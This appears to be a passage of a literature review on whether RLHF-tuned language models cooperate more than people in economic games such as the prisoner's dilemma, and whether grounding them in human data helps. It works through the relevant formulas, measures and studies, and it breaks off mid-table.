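# Cooperative bias in RLHF-tuned language-model agents and the effect of grounding them in real-world data

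## What the claim says and how cooperation is measured

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Most people use one only after its developers have trained it further to behave as an assistant, largely using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Many researchers suspect that this training also makes the models too cooperative. In economic games where players can either give up some of their own payoff to help the group or profit at the group's expense, tuned models often help more than human players do under comparable rules. Cooperative bias refers to this excess.

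In an early study, Brookins and DeBacker had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play one-round prisoner's dilemmas. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model cooperated 65.4% of the time on average, compared with 37% in a meta-analysis of experiments with people. The 65.4% figure is less certain than it appears because about 28% of the model's responses contained no clear choice.

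How much such a gap matters depends on what the model is for. Social scientists increasingly use models in place of human participants because simulated participants are cheap. Lu and colleagues review generative agent-based models, which are simulations where a prompted language model, instead of a fixed rule, makes each simulated person's decisions. In one simulated epidemic, ChatGPT decided every day whether each resident went out. When the prompt mentioned symptoms and case numbers, even healthy residents stayed at home, and the outbreak shrank greatly. If real residents are less considerate than the simulated ones, a health authority relying on the simulation would prepare for too small an epidemic.

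Models also act on people's behalf. Kundu, Tewolde and Berker (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents with goals set by their users increasingly encounter each other in strategic situations. A cooperative bias can help these users, since two agents that cooperate leave both users better off than two that defect, but an agent that keeps cooperating with an opponent who exploits it gives away its user's money.

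The claim bundles three questions:

- Do tuned models cooperate more than people when both play the same game?
- Does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) cause the excess, or does it predate that training?
- Does data about real people bring a model's behaviour closer to theirs?

Evidence for one part of the claim does not establish the others. A model might cooperate too much for reasons unrelated to human feedback, and real data might help whatever the cause. Models also do not always over-cooperate. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, all the modern models defected throughout the unmodified games.

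### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues a prompt, which is not quite the same as answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then moves on to executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

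All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example answers. RLHF follows. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted score. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used some 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

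Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Current assistants have often gone through several of these stages, and papers tend to call the result "aligned" whichever ones were used, so it is hard to attribute a behaviour to RLHF in particular.

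### Why anyone would expect a bias

There is a mathematical reason to expect preference tuning to shift behaviour, and it is short enough to work through. RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for straying from the model it started with, the reference model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write ref(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward of that answer. The best possible tuned model is then

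tuned(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive this by rearranging the objective. Average reward minus penalty turns out to equal β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the model and the right-hand side above. The first term does not depend on the model. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when two distributions coincide, so the optimum is to match the right-hand side exactly. The literature calls this an exponential tilt: tuning reweights what the reference model already does and favours whatever earns reward.

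Suppose a model cooperates 40% of the time before tuning, cooperating earns 1 more unit of reward than defecting, and β is 0.5. The odds of cooperating start at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The tilt multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, which gives odds of 4.93 and a cooperation rate of about 83%. With the same reward difference, the rate is 64% if β is 1 and 97% if β is 0.25.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which converts reward differences into the probability that a person prefers one answer, a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the cooperative answer in about 73% of comparisons. Even this modest preference can produce a model that cooperates nearly always if β is small. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by β, so a large β in that paper means a strong tilt.

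The example is idealised, since the reference model is normally the SFT model, not the base model, and real training only approximates the optimum. More importantly, the example assumes that raters reward cooperation. If raters instead preferred the shrewd player by the same margin, the same formula would lower cooperation from 40% to about 8%.

The assumption that raters reward cooperation needs a test, because research on raters supports it only loosely. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe the answers that evaluators approve of as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. This is plausible, but raters hardly ever judge moves in a game. Of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for generated text and 12.4% were open questions. A prisoner's dilemma would probably have been classed as "other",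 which made up 3.5%. The measured preferences of raters also have little to do with games. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length went with 5.56 more rating points, and the same increase in relevance with 3.69 more. Refusals and disclaimers went with 2.14 fewer. Concluding from this evidence that raters reward cooperation requires assuming that a reward model trained on essays and advice generalises to payoff tables in a way that favours cooperation.

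The reward model also introduces values of its own. Christian and colleagues compared how reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference was already present in the pretrained models. Some of what looks like the raters' taste may therefore come from pretraining.

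Models differ in how much they cooperate in games, which fits this. In *M-CARE* (2026), a catalogue of odd model behaviours, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B each showed 100% mutual cooperation across ten matches, while Llama 3.1 8B showed 52.8%.

According to the same work, RLHF is not the only cause of the cooperative bias, and measuring its contribution requires comparing base and tuned versions of the same model. Two large projects have since made this comparison. Shapira and colleagues found that base models predict human choices in repeated games better than their tuned versions do, and Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *COOPSHIFT* that post-training can lower cooperation.

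The tilt formula also holds for verifiable rewards, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) sets out, and only the source of the reward differs. A checker that scores mathematics doesn't score cooperation or defection, so the argument that raters approve of cooperation gives no reason to expect training on the checker's scores to make a model more cooperative.

### The games

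Five games account for most of the experiments.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Yet both would do better if both cooperated. When the game is repeated, a player who defects may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds, so cooperating can be in a selfish player's interest if further rounds are likely enough.

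The **public goods game** extends the problem to a group. Each player keeps an endowment or puts it into a pool, which grows by some factor and then pays out equally to everyone, contributors or not. Take three players with one unit each and a return of 0.6 per player for every unit contributed, one of the returns that Liu and colleagues tested. One player's earnings then depend on the others as follows:

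| Others who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A player who contributes always loses 0.4, because they give up 1 unit and get 0.6 back. The group gains 0.8, because the three players receive 0.6 each, or 1.8 in total, from that 1 unit. If all three follow their private interest and contribute nothing, each ends with 1.0 instead of the 1.8 they would have had if everyone had contributed.

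In the **dictator game**, one player divides a sum, say €10, and the other must accept the split. A purely selfish dictator keeps it all. In the **ultimatum game**, one player (the proposer) offers a split and the other (the responder) can reject it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, but people often reject low offers to punish the proposer.

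In the **trust game**, an investor decides how much of an endowment to send to a trustee. The amount sent is multiplied, typically by three, and the trustee then decides how much to return. Both can gain, though the trustee earns most by returning nothing. Liu and colleagues use a variant with two trustees and average over all three players, so the investor's decision counts for only a third of their cooperation rate for that game. Trust game results from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

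Wording also matters, because a model's training data contains a lot about the prisoner's dilemma and its answers may draw on that material. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) therefore calls the two actions blue and yellow, as earlier human experiments did, and never names the game to the models.

### Four ways to measure the gap

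The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player takes the cooperative action. It measures bias only when compared with a human benchmark, which changes with the rules of the game. In the human data that Gao and Raffo took from Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed between rounds, with the same payoffs. Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE, one of five small models that Gao and Raffo tested, cooperated 28.0% of the time with a fixed partner and 50.0% with changing ones. Averaging the two settings gives 39% for Phi and 42% for people, which hides that Phi cooperated too little in the first setting and too much in the second.

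Some papers instead measure distance from equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos record how often each player chose each action and take the straight-line distance from those frequencies to the nearest Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the distance runs from 0, when both players always defect, to 2, when both always cooperate. If both cooperate at the same rate, the distance is twice that rate. Two people cooperating at the meta-analysis's rate of 37% would score 0.74, so a model that scores 0 cooperates less than people do. People also cooperate more than the equilibrium predicts, so cooperation above equilibrium is not evidence of cooperative bias. The measure also ignores the order of moves. Two players can match the equilibrium frequencies even when one follows a pattern so regular that the other could win every round.

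A third approach is to test whether the model can predict what particular people did. Shapira and colleagues show a model the history of a game up to a human decision and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". They rescale these to add up to 1 and compute their Pearson correlation with the actual decisions. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Adding 20 percentage points to every predicted probability of cooperating would not change the correlation, so a low correlation shows that a model is poor at predicting which situations lead people to cooperate, but not whether it predicts too much cooperation overall.

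Log-likelihood does penalize such an error. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual choices. A higher (less negative) score is better, and confident mistakes lower it sharply. If people cooperate half the time, a model that always predicts a 50% chance of cooperation scores an average of −0.69 per decision in natural logarithms, while one that always predicts 90% scores −1.20.

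The last measure compares whole populations. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift individual cooperation rates to turn one distribution into the other. It picks up differences in spread that an average hides. Imagine four people, two of whom always cooperate and two of whom never do, and two attempts to simulate them:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | David | Average |
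|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin-flipping agents | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Swapped agents | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Both simulations match the human average but get every individual wrong. The Wasserstein distance from the human distribution is 0.5 for the coin-flipping agents, which reveals their error. For the swapped agents it is 0, because they have the right mix of characters assigned to the wrong people. Only a person-by-person comparison reveals their error, with a correlation of −1.

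LLM agents can roughly match how much people cooperate overall without matching how much individuals differ. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used LLM agents to rerun a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and kept a version of Llama 4 because its overall cooperation came closest to the human data. On a regular grid, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points between individuals, while the agents averaged 29.1% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. In an irregular network, where some players had many more neighbours, the agents' Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.091. Imaginary players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate came closer,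 at 0.074.

### What cooperation is not

Everyday language runs cooperation together with several other kinds of niceness, and RLHF might affect each of them differently.

Altruism means giving something up for someone else's benefit without expecting a return. The dictator game isolates altruism because the recipient cannot reward or punish the dictator. Cooperation in a repeated game may not be altruistic, since a selfish player can cooperate to keep a profitable partner. A model that gives generously as dictator may still defect in a prisoner's dilemma if it predicts that the other player will defect.

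An agent can sound agreeable without cooperating. According to Lambert, preference tuning is largely about style, and it produces the warm, engaging manner that people now expect from assistants. But a negotiating agent can thank the other side profusely and still refuse to move on price. Scoring transcripts for friendliness therefore doesn't measure whether an agent makes cooperative moves when those moves have payoffs.

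Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell its user what the user seems to want to hear. It favors the user, who may not be a player in the game. If the user remarks that only fools cooperate, a sycophantic model becomes more likely to defect. This is a practical concern for experiments, because a prompt that hints at the result the experimenter hopes for can lead the model to cooperate or defect.

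### Four forms of grounding

Grounding means tying an agent to data about real people or events, and it takes four main forms.

A persona is a description of a person in the prompt, which the model acts out. It can be as brief as a label or include dozens of measured traits. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues labelled agents as students, gave them a gender, or did both, and saw no real change in the results. A persona counts as grounding only if its content comes from data about real people. One of Shapira and colleagues' prompt variants told the model to be selfish, which is not grounding because it adds no information about anyone.

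A life story, which is an interview transcript or a first-person account of someone's background, is much longer than a list of attributes. It is meant to convey information about character that the list leaves out. In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the decision and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The passages may describe people or events, for example in accounts of past negotiations or in news reports.

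These three methods change only the prompt, x in the tilt formula, and leave the post-trained weights unchanged. If tuning favours cooperative answers across a wide range of prompts, a better description of the person may not remove that preference.

Training on human data changes the model's weights. It works like supervised fine-tuning, except that the target is the choice a participant made, including defections, rather than an answer a rater would approve of. This addresses the suspected cause most directly, but it needs many recorded decisions. A model can also learn the habits of one experiment without learning how people behave in the next, so a convincing test has to use games or people absent from the training data.

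## Language models against human players in social dilemmas

Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, compared GPT-3.5 with laboratory participants in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. This result is now historical, since their replication files date the runs to June 2023. The prompt, which Lu and colleagues reproduce, called the two actions A and B, gave the payoffs in euros and asked the model to pretend to be a human. The answers may therefore show either what the model tends to do or what it predicts a person would do. If they are predictions, the 65% figure is inaccurate and tells us little about the model's own tendency to cooperate.

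The 28% of replies without a clear choice cannot account for the whole gap between GPT-3.5's cooperation rate and the human rate of 37%. If the 65.4% refers only to clear replies, cooperative choices made up 47% of all replies (0.654 × 0.72). GPT-3.5 would then have cooperated ten percentage points more often than people even if every unclear reply were counted as a defection. The size of the gap is less certain, because the 37% pools many human experiments and people cooperate less when defecting has a much higher payoff.

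In the dictator game, the model gave away more than people do on average. It never kept the whole sum, although some people do.

### Opponents of varying hostility

Testing how a player reacts to being exploited requires more than one round. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 play 100-round matches against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability from 0 to 1, and repeated each match 100 times. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history of play, and accuracy was 80 to 100% on most questions.

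Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with opponents that cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer, but switched steeply to cooperation once that share passed 60 to 70%. GPT-3.5 responded less to its opponent's behavior. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with opponents that mostly defected, but didn't reach full cooperation with one that never defected. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds with every opponent except the one that always cooperated, with which it cooperated nearly 100% of the time.

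Llama 3's odd jump makes sense if it played something like Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time first defects in round 10 on average, so a strict Grim Trigger player would cooperate with it in only about 10 of the 100 rounds. When Fontana and colleagues fitted known strategies to the moves, Grim Trigger described Llama 3 best at every opponent cooperation rate. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best-fitting strategy changed from Grim Trigger to unconditional cooperation as the opponent cooperated more often.

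The study concludes that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperate more than people. However, the models played against random opponents, while the human benchmark comes from earlier experiments in which people played each other. A random opponent doesn't react to what a player does, so defecting against it raises the player's payoff every round and brings no retaliation. Cooperating with it only lowers that payoff, whereas cooperating with a person can encourage them to cooperate later. People might also cooperate with a random opponent that often cooperates, but that needs testing. The experiment is better evidence that the models differ from each other than that they differ from people.

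Fontana and colleagues also found that how generous Llama 2 appeared depended on how much of the game's history its prompt contained. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within five to ten rounds. If the prompt contained the full history, it then drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. If the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers suspect that the return to cooperation came from a preference for positive words combined with difficulty using long prompts. They used the ten-round memory in their main experiment, and including the full history would have made Llama 2 look much more cooperative.

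Nor was forgiveness universal among early models. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 retaliated repeatedly after a single defection.

### Fixed partners and strangers

Gao and Raffo used human data from a laboratory experiment in Brussels, reported in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022). Participants played 100 rounds, some with the same partner throughout and others with a new partner every round. The experimenters did not announce when the game would end. People cooperated about twice as often with a fixed partner, as one would expect, since a partner for only one round cannot retaliate later.

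Gao and Raffo gave five small open models the same payoffs and number of rounds. The three models for which they give rates in both conditions show how little the human pattern carried over:

| | Fixed partner | Changing partners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | −27.6 points |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | −5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% | +22 points |

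Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, like Phi, cooperated more with changing partners.

The missing response is more informative than the high average. An average can be high for reasons unrelated to how a model treats other players, or nearly so, such as the payoffs, a suspicious group of human participants or the order of the options. (Gao and Raffo's prompt listed the cooperative action, blue, first.) These influences are present in both conditions, so they should largely cancel when the two are compared. A constant excess would also be fairly harmless, because a researcher could correct a model that always cooperated 20 points too often by subtracting 20 points. No such correction exists for a model that fails to react or reacts in the wrong direction. If the Brussels experiment had used copies of Qwen instead of people, researchers would have concluded that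 keeping the same partner makes no difference, and with Phi they would have concluded that strangers cooperate better.

The comparison in the table is imperfect, though, because more than the partner changed for the models. In the fixed condition, both agents could see the history of the game. In the changing-partner condition, one agent was told that its opponents would change and was given no history with them, while its opponent had no memory. People in Brussels always saw what their last partner had done, even when their next partner was someone new, so they could learn that strangers often defected.

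The models also played copies of themselves, so Qwen never faced a defection. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate 100% of the time in this setup, but so would two Grim Trigger players, who cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. Part of the decline in human cooperation, by contrast, was probably a reaction to other people's defections. Gao and Raffo leave repeated runs to future work, so Phi's rise could partly be chance. One early defection can affect the rest of a long game between two agents that remember past moves.

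They also report that Qwen earned 300 points in both conditions, while people earned 212 with fixed partners and 157 with changing ones. These scores follow from the cooperation rates, so they aren't separate evidence that the models play well. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates at rate p with a partner who cooperates at rate q earns 3q + (1 − p) points per round. If everyone cooperates at the same average rate c, average earnings are 1 + 2c, and a rate of 56.1% gives exactly the 212.2 points that people earned with fixed partners over 100 rounds. Qwen earned more because it played against copies of itself, which always cooperated. Among strangers who cooperate 28.5% of the time, a player who always cooperates would earn about 86 points and one who always defects about 186.

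### The prospect of another round

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) avoided the problem of identical opponents by having four copies each of six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) play in one mixed pool. They recreated an experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. In some sessions, chance decided after each round whether the game continued, and the players knew the probability. In others, the players knew the exact number of rounds.

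| Game | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3% | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Chance of another round: 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Chance of another round: 50% | 27.4% | 38.4% | 100% |
| Chance of another round: 75% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 98.7% |

The first two rows describe the same game, because a game with no chance of continuing lasts one round. People cooperated about equally often in both versions, but the models cooperated twice as often in the second, perhaps because mentioning continuation in the prompt suggests a lasting relationship. As another round became more likely, people's cooperation quadrupled, while the models' average barely changed. The two averages are almost identical in the last row, so testing only that condition would have revealed no bias.

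Qwen's results left open whether it cooperated unconditionally. Claude 3.5 appears to have done so, but only under one wording, cooperating almost every time even though over 60% of all moves in these sessions were defections. When it knew the number of rounds, it cooperated in just 25 to 38% of decisions.

The average cooperation rate of the six models describes none of them well. Claude 3.5 raised it, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost always defected, lowered it, so a different selection of models would have given a different average. The models' cooperation responded somewhat to the prospect of future rounds, rising from 16% to 24% when the known number of rounds rose from one to four, compared with 10% to 21% for people.

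The human results are as open to question as the others. Across the experiments described so far, people cooperated between 9% and 56% of the time, depending on the rules, so a model that cooperated 37% of the time in every game would cooperate far more than people in one game and less than people in another. Montero-Porras and colleagues also found that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people still learning the game. The participants were not a broad sample of the population, either. Zheng and colleagues' prompt cast the models as undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to match the original sessions, and it is unclear how well students or volunteers in Brussels represent the public that a policy simulation is meant to model.

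### A review of fifteen studies

The results of single experiments depend heavily on their rules, so a pattern across many games would be more convincing. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) looks for such a pattern in fifteen studies of bargaining, cooperation, coordination and auctions published between 2022 and 2026. He finds that the differences run in a consistent direction, with models fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people.

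These descriptions differ in direction, however. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating more means moving away from the equilibrium. In a beauty contest, where the winner is the player who guesses the number closest to a set fraction of the average guess, the models moved towards the equilibrium. In coordination games, where players need to match their choices, the models did worse than people. If departures in either direction count as support for the pattern, it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

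Teo's methods weaken his evidence further. He took the sizes of the differences from abstracts and web searches, and marks many as "not extractable". For cooperation games, he could verify only one pair of rates, Brookins and DeBacker's 65% and 37%. According to his table, two of the fifteen studies had no human participants for comparison. The table also lists Llama 3 as less cooperative than people in Fontana and colleagues' experiment, but their full analysis found it roughly human-like with friendly opponents and more cooperative than people with hostile ones.

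Mei and colleagues compared GPT models with 88,595 people who had played on the teaching platform MobLab, a far larger human sample than in the laboratory experiments. The models were more considerate of others than the average player, yet statistically indistinguishable from a random one. A model can therefore be more generous than average and still fall within the human range. This may be good enough for a single agent but not for a simulated population, because every member would fall at the same point in that range.

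Teo explains the differences by arguing that people depart from the textbook solution because their ability to calculate is limited, while models retrieve that solution from their training text. This explanation fits over-cooperation badly, because the textbook solution to a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and GPT-3.5 mostly cooperated. It fits models that reason at length better. One study in the review found that stronger reasoning brought results in ultimatum games closer to the theoretical solution than to human results.

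The worry about familiar games is still sound, because a model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs even when loaded words such as "Cooperate" are replaced with colours, as Gao and Raffo did. Teo proposes two better tests. The first is to reword the same game at least five times, on the theory that human behaviour should stay stable while answers retrieved from training text should vary. Zheng and colleagues come close to this test with two versions of a one-round game, in which people's behaviour was stable but the models' was not. The second is to invent games and check beforehand that their payoffs and names do not appear in the major public training datasets.

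### A network of players

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the largest matched human experiment, in which 625 people played on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 played on an irregular network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, and a defector earned 10 from a cooperator. All other payoffs were zero. This is a weak form of the dilemma, since a player earns nothing from a defecting neighbour whether they cooperate or defect.

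Irregular networks did not encourage cooperation among people, although theory had suggested they would. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes cooperation starting at about 60% and settling at about 35% on both networks.

In the simulation, a language-model agent replaced each person. Its prompt listed every neighbour's last move and earnings, called the actions green and brown, and told the agent to maximise its own earnings. The prompt also said that the neighbours were human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this changed the agents' behaviour substantially.

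Llama 4 reproduced the broad pattern of cooperation, which fell early and then stabilised at similar levels on both networks. The correlation between the simulated and human curves was 0.61 on the grid and 0.62 on the irregular network, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points per round. Changes from one round to the next matched less well, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.15 respectively. The researchers had picked Llama 4 for its fit on the grid, which partly explains the match there and makes the irregular network the fairer test.

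Both the human experiment and the simulation included a version in which the connections changed at random every round. This gives a second look at what happens when partners change. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
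| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

People cooperated about 8 points less on both networks when their neighbours changed. The agents also cooperated less on the grid, by 5 points, but they cooperated 5 points more on the irregular network. Unlike in Gao and Raffo's experiment, these agents saw their neighbours' previous moves in both conditions and met plenty of defectors, so a lack of information can't easily explain why they responded differently from people. Changing neighbours also made people differ more from each other, while it made the agents differ less.

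The agents' uniformity on the grid is not very surprising. They were all copies of one model with four neighbours each, so only chance and local history could set them apart. Hypothetical players who cooperated at random at the human average rate matched the real people on the grid about as well as the best simulation did, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.085 against 0.081. The researchers take this to mean that chance can largely explain the differences between people there. This seems to overstate the role of chance, because the distance would have been close to zero if people had really behaved like the random players. Instead, the random players' individual cooperation rates were off by 8.5 percentage points on average, and the best simulation's were off by almost as much.

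#### How players respond to their neighbours

A stricter test is conditional cooperation, or how a player's next move depends on what the neighbours just did. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), which reports an earlier grid experiment, found that people who had just defected rarely cooperated next, whatever their neighbours had done, while people who had just cooperated were more responsive to them. Researchers call players who behave this way "moody" conditional cooperators. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012) showed that mixing these players with steady cooperators and steady defectors is enough to explain why the shape of the network makes no difference.

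The Llama 4 agents reached a similar collective result through different individual behaviour. They often reacted more strongly to their neighbours than people did, and on the grid their response after a defection sloped the opposite way from the human one. The typical error in the predicted chance of cooperating there was 24 percentage points after a defection and 40 after a cooperative move. Errors of this size make it risky to use the simulation to predict the effect of a new policy. If a policy caused a few players in each neighbourhood to cooperate, its effect would depend on how the others responded, and the agents did not reproduce those responses accurately.

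Some human participants may have played without a stable strategy, so the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random. On the grid, the correlation of the curves rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the correlation of the round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The share of decisions that repeated the player's previous move rose from 57.9% to 63.3%, close to the human 64.0%, but with changing neighbours on the grid it fell further below the human level. The error in conditional cooperation after a cooperative move shrank from 40 points to about 26, which is still large.

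Among the proportions of random players tested, 60% brought the simulated curve closest to the human one, with a typical error of 5 points. Random players cooperate half the time, and the Llama 4 agents had cooperated too little, so adding random players raised the average towards the human level. The good collective fit therefore does not show that most of the human participants chose at random.

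#### Nine models and two altered ones

The initial comparison of nine models offers little support for a general cooperative bias. Qwen3 32B cooperated most, and the researchers rank it as the second-closest match to people, after Llama 4. If that ranking reflects average cooperation, the other seven models must all have cooperated less than people, because any model between the human rate and Qwen's would have ranked closer than Qwen. If a model failed ten times to answer in the required format, the program recorded a cooperative move. This never happened with Llama 4, but it may have inflated other models' cooperation.

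Two of the nine were "abliterated" versions of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Abliteration edits a tuned model's weights to weaken its tendency to refuse requests. Both versions followed different paths from their originals, which suggests that changes to alignment-related behaviour can affect cooperation in a network. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, because abliteration leaves most of what a model learned in post-training in place and may disturb other abilities. The larger version was also compressed, which can itself alter a model's answers.

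None of these experiments alone shows that RLHF causes cooperative bias. A gap between people and a tuned model could come from the pretraining text, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or the prompt. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 doesn't separate these causes, since the two models differ in much more than their tuning. Gao and Raffo call four of their five models "Instruct" but list the fifth simply as Gemma 7B, the name Google gave the base model. If they used the base model, then a model without any post-training cooperated about 90% of the time, which hints that RLHF is not the cause.

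## Predicting human choices with 120 pairs of models

In March 2026, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each pair consisted of the base and tuned versions of the same model. The study measured how well each version predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in economic games, not how much the models themselves cooperate. In games with several rounds, the base models outperformed the tuned ones by a wide margin.

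The models range from 135 million to 72 billion parameters, and 32 of the pairs come from Alibaba's Qwen family. The tuned versions, with names such as Instruct, Chat and RL, went through different kinds of post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### From a recorded decision to a score

The human decisions in three of the four kinds of game come from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), which used a platform for two-player games with written messages. The study recruited 3,405 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks and paid them a base rate of $6 an hour plus a bonus based on their success. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that can lose value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one product. In persuasion, a seller who knows whether the product is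 good tries over repeated rounds to persuade a buyer to buy it.

The fourth kind is repeated matrix games, in which a small payoff table completely defines each game. The two games are the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. This data comes from the 2025 journal version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, which added human players.

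A sample bargaining game in the appendix to *GLEE* shows how a prediction works. Alice and Bob have ten rounds to divide $1,000. Each round of delay makes the money worth 10% less to Bob but doesn't change its value to Alice. Alice opens by offering Bob $100, and Bob has to accept or reject. Suppose a model, given the game so far, assigns a probability of 0.27 to "accept", 0.63 to "reject", and the remaining 0.10 to words that aren't valid answers. Dividing 0.27 by 0.90, the total for the two valid answers, gives a predicted chance of acceptance of 30%.

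The researchers then correlate such predictions with what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. An invented example with four offers shows what this rewards:

| Participant's decision | Base model's prediction | Tuned model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reject (0) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Accept (1) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Reject (0) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Accept (1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

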